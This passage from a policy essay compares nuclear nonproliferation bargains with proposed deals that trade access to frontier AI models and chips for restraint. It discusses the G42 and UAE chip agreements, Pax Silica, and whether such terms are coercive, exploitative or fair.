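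Talks resumed in April 2025. According to press reports, the United States proposed a regional consortium that would enrich uranium for Iran and its neighbours under IAEA supervision. Iran was willing to discuss a consortium if the plant stood on Iranian soil, the outcome Washington most wanted to avoid. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, publicly rejected the American terms in early June. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later.

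The two governments met again in February 2026. American officials said afterwards that they had offered Iran free fuel for a civilian programme if it gave up enrichment, and that it had refused. Just before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the Omani foreign minister, who was mediating, said that Iran had agreed not to accumulate enriched uranium.

American officials treated Iran's refusal of free fuel as proof that it wanted a bomb. The refusal is weak evidence of that, because a state with no military ambitions might also have refused an offer from a government that had left the previous deal and had bombed its plants eight months earlier.

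### Did unreliable supply justify enrichment?

Iran's claim can be checked against the size of its plant. Fuelling a reactor like Bushehr takes roughly 100,000 separative work units a year. If each of the 5,060 centrifuges permitted in 2015 did about 0.9 units a year, they would have needed more than 20 years to make one year's fuel. A significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90% takes about 5,800 units, which the same machines could have done in about 15 months.

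Iran said it would build many more centrifuges to fuel future power stations. But it would still have needed Russian designs and Russian permission to make fuel assemblies for its Bushehr reactor, so enrichment alone would not have ended its dependence on Russia. It could have bought reserve fuel for far less than the cost of the programme and the sanctions.

The claim fits the research reactor much better. That reactor needs only a little uranium enriched to just under 20%, few sellers would deal with Iran, and Iran made its own fuel for it after the swap failed. But the claim does not explain the uranium enriched to 60%, of which Iran had about 440 kg by June 2025. This contained more than ten significant quantities, and no power reactor in Iran could use it. The claim also does not explain why Iran hid its first enrichment plants from inspectors.

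Unreliable fuel supply gave Iran a reason to want some enrichment and an argument for it that other importing states found persuasive. The scale, secrecy and level of its enrichment suggest that it also wanted the option of building a bomb. A better supply guarantee might have removed the argument without changing the programme much.

### G42 and Chinese equipment

The AI deal that comes closest to a completed exchange involves G42, an Emirati company chaired by the country's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan. American politicians distrusted G42, and the House Select Committee on China reported that it had extensive ties to Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research.

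G42 gave up a good deal to change this. According to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, G42 representatives told visiting researchers in late 2024 that the firm had sold its stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance in November 2023. They also said it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although one of them admitted that a sizable part had already lost much of its value.

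In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. The agreement included removing Huawei's equipment, according to a New York Times report cited by Fast Company Middle East. Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*, reported that Washington liked the deal because it removed Huawei. Late that year the United States reportedly approved exports of Nvidia chips to a Microsoft-run data centre in the UAE.

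In the UAE's case, access was explicitly offered in return for separating from China in AI. Several Emirati officials told CSIS researchers that this separation was a critical condition for working with the United States, and that America's technological lead was the main reason they were willing to do it. CSIS warned that if the lead disappeared, the UAE might turn back to Chinese companies, as it had for 5G networks.

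Microsoft's staff saw the Huawei equipment being removed, and Pentagon contractors reportedly audited the data centres it ran. The deal also reportedly barred G42 from using Microsoft's services or the chips for surveillance, and from sharing them with other governments without permission. It was harder to tell how far the rest of the country had moved away from China. Some of G42's Chinese investments reportedly went to Lunate, a new fund overseen by the same national security adviser. The state telecommunications company e& kept working with both Huawei and Microsoft.

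The United States got the UAE to change suppliers and gained some control over who used the chips. The UAE did not promise to stop building AI. Abu Dhabi's institutes have trained their own models throughout, including the open-weight Falcon series, and the known terms don't forbid this. The UAE's commitments are closer to a ban on re-exporting a reactor than to a promise not to enrich uranium.

### Chips for the Gulf

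G42 and Khazna, a data-centre company it controls, were building three sites for Microsoft, totalling 160 megawatts. Microsoft meant to use them mainly to run models, so they come fairly close to hosted access inside the recipient's country. But G42 wanted 10 to 100 times as much capacity.

The later deals went much further. In May 2025 the two governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation, including a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build and operate with American companies. The campus's first 500 megawatts would run about 400,000 H100 chips, at the power use per chip assumed earlier for a hidden cluster. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and the Saudi company Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

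Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not specify. Unnamed officials cited by The Edge Singapore said the wider agreements contain terms against passing technology to adversaries. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a monitoring system, which G42 is testing, that is meant to track every workload on the chips and let American officials confirm in real time who is using them. That would be more intrusive than anything the IAEA does in a reactor, but an American official called the arrangement voluntary, so G42 could presumably stop.

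The UAE gained much wider legal access to advanced chips in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out a rule that lets Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 receive the chips without a licence. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, can also receive them in the UAE without a licence, as can their subsidiaries. Other firms there still need a licence, but they can apply to join the list of exempt companies and should get a decision within 30 days.

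The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department gives notice. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply again. These terms make clear that the United States wants them to become American. The UAE keeps the data centres and the electricity supply, but its leading AI company would come under American law.

The deadline gives Washington leverage over future deliveries but not over chips that G42 already has, so the arrangement is safer for the UAE than hosted access and riskier for the United States. Because the Gulf deals included chips, they aren't evidence that hosted access alone would have secured the same commitments. G42's desire for more capacity suggests that hosted access might not have been enough.

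The rule is also a poor test of what restraint can earn, because it credits the UAE with effective export controls but also mentions Emirati help in the war against Iran and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. Critics suspected another motive. The rule promises a favourable review of chip exports involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency issued by a firm linked to the Trump family for a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the commerce secretary testify about the rule.

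Few states could copy the UAE, which has the money, energy and location that American companies want. Even so, its officials complained in late 2024 that the requirements kept changing, and one told CSIS researchers that "as a partner we need stability". Since then the United States has introduced a worldwide system of chip limits, announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw that system, and written a separate rule for the UAE.

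### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Seven countries signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain pact, in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the pact's aim as drawing a political and material perimeter around the semiconductor industry.

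The declaration, published with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), lists frontier models among the technologies on which members might cooperate. Its main commitment on access is that members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology. This is a promise to try, like the "fullest possible exchange" in Article IV of the NPT. The declaration doesn't define a trusted partner or describe what happens to a state that loses that status.

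The obligations on members are just as loose. Members support cooperation on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control", and they intend to act against unfair trade practices. The text does not limit what models or chip clusters a member may build.

On 15 November 2026 ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes a shared definition of what needs protection, which covers technologies whose theft or transfer could give an adversary a military or economic advantage, and infrastructure such as ports, power grids and data networks. The declaration also proposes five working groups, on subjects ranging from AI adoption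 to supply chain security.

Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the agreement creates no treaty-like duties or trade bans. Members still have to decide how to carry it out. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

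Signing did not even protect a member from new American controls. On the day of the ceremony, the Commerce Department released a rule on the remote use of advanced chips, explained in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A data centre abroad now needs a licence for such chips if it provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule took effect four days after Singapore signed. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries, because of the risk that the chips would end up in China.

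The rule exempts many American companies operating in those countries, so Singapore can still get computing power from them, but it has less assurance of getting chips for its own firms. Members of Pax Silica may gain in other ways. An Emirati minister told The National (2026) that joining would speed up American approval of the country's investments. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for Cohere, told Axios that governments were deciding to join, use American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't".

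Pax Silica is therefore a group for protecting supply chains, whose members hope for access. The G42 deals come closer to a bargain because each side could point to something the other had delivered.

| Case | Benefit | Restraint | Checks | Result | Fallback and other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | Two reactors, fuel oil, better relations | Plutonium freeze | IAEA at declared sites | Freeze held for eight years; reactors never finished; bomb test in 2006 | Own plutonium and secret enrichment; fear of war |
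| UAE, 2009 | Permission to buy reactors with American technology | No enrichment or reprocessing | IAEA, with Additional Protocol | Four reactors running; promise kept | No programme to give up; American protection |
| Iran, fuel swap, 2009–10 | Research reactor fuel | Export of 1,200 kg of uranium | IAEA | No exchange | Own enrichment; dispute over who went first |
| Iran, 2015 | Relief from sanctions | Limits on enrichment | Extensive IAEA inspection | Iran complied; United States left in 2018; Iran then exceeded the limits | Own enrichment; sanctions mattered more than technology |
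| G42 and Gulf chips, since 2023 | Investment, cloud services, chips | No Chinese equipment; limits on users | Microsoft, audits, reports to Washington | Chips delivered; no limit on training models | Chinese suppliers; Emirati money and military ties |
| Pax Silica, since 2025 | Effort to provide access | Cooperation on protecting technology | None specified | Membership growing; new chip controls on one signatory | Members' own programmes; trade and investment |

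## Whether the trade is fair

In the seventh premise, a bargain is legitimate if a recipient could reasonably accept its terms, knowing what every other party gives and gets. This is separate from whether the bargain works. If a supplier frightened a small state into permanently abandoning its training programme, the bargain would work but be unfair. A fair treaty could still fail because inspectors missed a hidden cluster.

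Fairness may still affect whether a bargain lasts. Some American conservatives argue that governments decide about nuclear weapons on security grounds, and that complaints about unfairness are an excuse. In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald replies that states with no interest in a bomb make the same complaints. The NPT has survived decades of these complaints, but she argues that they make non-nuclear states reluctant to accept new duties, such as stricter inspections.

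### Coercion

The charge that the bargain is coercive has four premises:

1. A proposal is a threat if a state that refuses it ends up worse off than it otherwise would be, or ought to be.
2. A state that refuses the restraint ends up worse off in this way, because it gets no access.
3. A state that depends on the model has no reasonable choice but to agree.
4. No state can reasonably accept terms that another has imposed by threat.

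So the bargain is unfair.

The argument depends on the baseline, which is philosophers' term for the situation that the state's position after refusing is compared with. Robert Nozick's 1969 account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, uses the normal or expected course of events as the baseline. On this account, a robber who demands a wallet makes a threat, because people normally keep both their wallets and their lives, whereas a travel agent who charges for a holiday makes an offer, because people don't normally get holidays free.

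But "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who regularly beats a slave, then proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient would prefer, so he counts the proposal as a threat.

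In his 1987 book on coercion, Alan Wertheimer argues that a proposal is coercive if it meets two conditions. If the recipient refuses, the proposer will leave it worse off than it ought to be, usually by violating a right, and the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in.

Suppose a supplier offers an unreleased model to a state that has never had access to one. Refusing leaves the state with everything it had before and everything it has a right to, since no state has a right to a company's unreleased product. The proposal is therefore an offer by either baseline. The answer is less clear for a model that companies sell almost everywhere. A state that has not yet subscribed has reason to expect that it can, so a supplier that closes the market to it until it signs leaves it worse off than it expected to be.

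A state that has built its hospitals' record systems on a hosted model is in a weaker position. If the state agreed to the restraint at the start and later broke its promise, a supplier that cuts it off is like an electricity company disconnecting a customer who won't pay. But if the supplier sold access without conditions and demanded restraint only after the hospitals had come to depend on the model, both of Wertheimer's tests suggest coercion. India made a similar complaint about Tarapur.

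The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before, yet is only making a poorer offer. This example, from the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026), can be used to defend a supplier that gives its customers time to switch, but not one that gives a hospital only until tomorrow.

The supplier's government may also have used chip controls to block the state's fallback. David Zimmerman imagined an employer offering a destitute person on an island a job that pays barely enough to live on. The job is better than nothing. But Zimmerman would call the offer coercive if the employer had also stopped anyone from building a boat and the person would have done better without that interference.

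In the earlier worked example, a state's own programme was worth 80 to it and an open-weight model 70. Suppose chip controls make the programme impossible, and the supplier then offers a slow, restricted service worth 75. The state will accept, because its only alternative is the open-weight model. Without the controls it could have had 80, so the offer is coercive by Zimmerman's test. An offer of full access, worth 100, would not be coercive by that test even with the controls in place, because it is worth more to the state than its own programme.

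The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that in such cases the blocking is coercive, not the offer. The chip controls therefore need their own justification. A country that won't export its own chips is declining to sell the islander a boat. Pressing the Netherlands and Japan to withhold chip-making machines comes closer to stopping the islander from building one. Even that may be justified if nobody should run a large unmonitored cluster, since the state denied the machines then loses nothing it ought to have had. But a government can hardly argue this while its own companies run such clusters.

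The best reply to the charge of coercion is that a supplier does not threaten anyone by withholding a benefit it does not owe. This reply works for unreleased models, but not when the supplier adds conditions to a service people already depend on, or when its offer looks good only because it has removed a better option.

### Exploitation

A deal can be voluntary and still be unfair. Someone who sells a bottle of water to a hiker lost in the desert for $1,000 leaves both of them better off, but has taken advantage of the hiker. Applied to hosted access, the argument is:

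1. A deal that benefits both sides can still take unfair advantage of one of them.
2. It does so if the stronger side gets terms that it could not get in a competitive market.
3. A few companies control the most advanced models, and some recipients have poor alternatives.
4. These companies and their governments can therefore demand more than competing suppliers could.

So the terms are likely to be exploitative.

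A recipient can gain from a deal and still get less than it would have got on fair terms. A common reply to the charge of unfairness therefore leaves open what fair terms would be. The reply, which Richard calls the nonworseness claim in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*, is that a deal cannot be wrong if both sides gain from it and neither had a duty to make it. If the supplier may refuse to deal at all, the reasoning goes, it cannot be worse to deal on terms the recipient prefers to nothing.

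An equal division of the gains is a poor standard of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a hiker who values survival at $1 million and buys lifesaving water for $1,000. The hiker gets 99.9% of the gain, so by that standard he would be exploiting the seller. A poor country might likewise gain far more from a medical model than the supplier earns, without exploiting anyone.

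Wertheimer's standard for a fair price is the price in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side takes special advantage of the other's ignorance or vulnerability. In the seventeenth century, John Locke similarly thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100. By the same standard, a supplier would exploit a state by charging it several times the usual price because its hospitals could not switch.

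Wertheimer's test is harder to apply to restraint. Competing suppliers would win customers by asking for less restraint, until one asked for none, so by that test any demand for restraint seems unfair. However, restraint on dangerous technology also protects people outside the deal, whereas a high price benefits only the seller. Competition might also lead shops to stop checking licences for explosives, but that would not be a reason to abolish the licences.

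The test therefore works best on terms that mainly benefit the supplier, such as the price, a duty to use one cloud company, or a ban on harmless competing products. Competition would remove most of these terms. The restraint itself needs a separate justification, based on the danger it prevents.

A deal can pass the test and still be unfair in some respects. Kuyumcuoğlu's *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* quotes the philosopher Ruth Sample, who objected that Wertheimer never explains why the market price should count as fair. Hillel Steiner's theory finds exploitation where one side gains more, and the other less, because of an earlier injustice. Wiaterek and Snoeij similarly object that talk of sharing AI's "benefits" seems to deny the extractive roots of the profits. If they are right, some recipients could claim a share of the gains as well as a normal price. Wertheimer himself accepted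 that a price might be free of exploitation without being just overall.

### "Nuclear apartheid"

India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests that autumn in the journal Foreign Affairs. Singh (1998), in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, asked why nuclear deterrence should work in the West but not in India. The United States protected its allies with its own weapons, while India lay between two nuclear-armed neighbours and had no such protection. Singh's argument extends to AI:

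1. The security interests of all states are equally legitimate.
2. A rule may treat states unequally only for a reason that those with the worse terms could accept.
3. The NPT lets five states keep weapons that the other members renounce, and an AI bargain would let suppliers train models that recipients may not.
4. The advantage this gives the five states, or the suppliers, is not such a reason.

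So both arrangements are unfair, unless someone can offer a better reason.

Joseph Nye, a Harvard professor and former US assistant secretary of defense, argued in the Taipei Times (2005) that most states support the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they would be less safe if more of their neighbours had the bomb. Each new arsenal also adds risks of accident and theft for people who never agreed to them, and may lead a rival to build its own. Singh's essay, for example, describes Pakistan's tests, about two weeks after India's, as predictable.

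Nye thought impartial states could accept unequal possession of nuclear weapons if the owners kept them only for self-defence, took special care to avoid using them, helped preserve every state's independence, and reduced their arsenals as political conditions allowed.

This is a good argument for having five nuclear powers instead of thirty, but not for keeping the same five forever. Singh's solution is no more equal, because India escaped the worse terms by arming itself and left more than 180 other states under them.

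The argument from shared security applies to AI only where the forbidden models would endanger third parties. It is strong for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but weak for one that would only take customers from the supplier. The argument also requires the supplier to be a safer owner of such a model than the recipient, and recipients may doubt this if the supplier's own agencies use the model for spying.

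### The record on disarmament

The treaty's main answer to the charge that its rules are unequal is Article VI, which requires members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must pursue such negotiations and bring them to a conclusion.

The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But the nuclear powers are modernising their remaining weapons, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. In 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to 13 steps towards disarmament, but in 2005 the United States and others refused to acknowledge that commitment. Tannenwald argues that non-nuclear states accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a way to end nuclear inequality, but now see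 it as a way to manage that inequality.

The inspections are unequal too, since the five nuclear powers volunteer only a tiny fraction of their facilities. By contrast, the treaty banning chemical weapons applies the same prohibitions and checks to every member.

The dispute over Iran was one obstacle at the 2026 review conference. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously. The five powers agreed on little, but Flatoff and Kimball report that they worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists passages that were removed or weakened in the final version, including calls for a successor to New START, criticism of growing arsenals, and the principle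 that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told the nuclear powers afterwards that they were wrong to expect other states to keep their promises if they themselves neglected Article VI. The non-nuclear states have had less leverage since 1995. Until then the treaty had a fixed term of 25 years, and they could have made its renewal depend on progress towards disarmament. They extended it indefinitely, and Article VI still has no deadline, measure of progress or penalty. Recipients of AI access could keep their leverage by signing for a fixed term.

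### Equal restraint for AI suppliers

The simplest form of equal restraint would be a single limit on training for everyone, such as the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. But a supplier that stopped training stronger models would have less to offer. If open-weight developers were allowed to catch up to the cap, their models would soon be nearly as good as the hosted one. Hosted access would then give states little reason to accept the limit, and they would have to accept it mainly because others did.

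Under a looser version, suppliers could keep training beyond the recipients' limit, but would accept the same inspections, stop at agreed signs of danger and share the safety benefits. This would keep their offer valuable but also leave them ahead of the recipients. Hatz cites the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, as a warning. According to one of the studies Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

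AI companies and their staff made several proposals in 2026 that would limit suppliers. In June Anthropic declined to pause on its own, arguing that this would only change who led the field. According to Quartz (2026), it said a credible slowdown would need leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. That is close to equal restraint, at least among suppliers. But Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, also called that month for export controls on chips and for democracies to keep leading. Those policies would preserve the gap between suppliers and many recipients.

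In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September.

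Amodei's November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed American laws that would let the government block risky training, and would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

Waiting 90 days is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up frontier training. Recipients also could not enforce these proposals, which are requests to the US government or ideas for American law. They would have to be written into a treaty to count as the suppliers' side of a bargain. Financial interests are another obstacle, since roughly 40% of the stock market is now tied to AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

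### Who writes the rules and hears appeals

Recipients could object to the way the rules are made even if they liked the rules themselves:

1. Those who must obey a rule should have a say in writing it and a way to challenge how others apply it.
2. Under hosted access, a company and its government write the conditions, decide who has broken them and impose the penalty.
3. A recipient can protest, but it has no vote and no neutral body to appeal to.

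So a recipient could not reasonably accept this arrangement, however good the current rules were.

The IAEA gives its members more say. Every member has one vote in its General Conference, which elects 22 of the 35 members of the Board of Governors, spread across the world's regions. The outgoing Board chooses the other 13, mostly states with advanced nuclear industries. Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state can ask the Board to consider questions about how the agreement applies and can take many disputes to arbitration.

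These rights are weakest when the accusation is most serious. If the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons, the state cannot take that finding to arbitration. The Board can also report the state to the UN Security Council, where the five nuclear powers each have a veto. Even so, states have much stronger rights than foreign users of Claude had in June 2026.

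A supplier could reply that it owns the model, that it must be able to act within hours when someone finds a dangerous flaw, and that states seeking a dangerous capability should not write the rules that restrict it. Owning the model justifies refusing to sell a new product, but it does not make the supplier an impartial judge of whether another state has kept a treaty promise. The need for speed justifies suspending access first and holding a hearing soon afterwards. Recipients can vote on the rules without any one of them having a veto.

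Many developing countries want more than a vote on the terms of access. Wiaterek and Snoeij write that countries of the "Global Majority", roughly those outside the rich West, stress control over AI for their own development and sovereignty as AI economies. They suggest that India could use its large market to demand both access to frontier models and the means to develop its own. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, that called for helping developing countries build AI capacity. The Emirati request to help design the controls was more modest.

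Some of these demands conflict with the bargain, because recipients would give up the ability to develop frontier models. Suppliers could meet them only in part, for example by training engineers and supplying chips for models below the agreed limit. Wiaterek and Snoeij also give recipients a reason to distrust vague promises. Countries that provided genetic resources for health research have usually not received a corresponding share of the products, such as those for fighting pandemics.

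### Conditions for fair terms

The replies to these objections hold only under certain conditions:

- The supplier states the restraint before the recipient comes to rely on the model. It does not add conditions to an existing service, and a state that declines to renew gets time to move its hospitals elsewhere.
- The offer is better than what the state could have had if the supplier's government had not blocked its alternatives. Any chip controls have a safety reason that applies to friends and rivals alike.
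- Every restraint prevents a danger to others. Prices and commercial terms are no worse than competing suppliers would offer.
- Suppliers accept inspection and limits on their own dangerous work, with dates and measures. The treaty expires after a fixed term unless recipients agree to renew it.
- Recipients vote on the rules, and a body that neither the supplier nor its government controls hears appeals. In an emergency the supplier may suspend access first, but it must restore access if it loses the appeal.

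A supplier that met these conditions would lose some of its power to secure restraint. It could no longer use a hospital's dependence to extract a new promise, or block a state's alternatives to make a poor offer look attractive. It would have to offer recipients something better than they could otherwise get, both at the start and at each renewal of the treaty.
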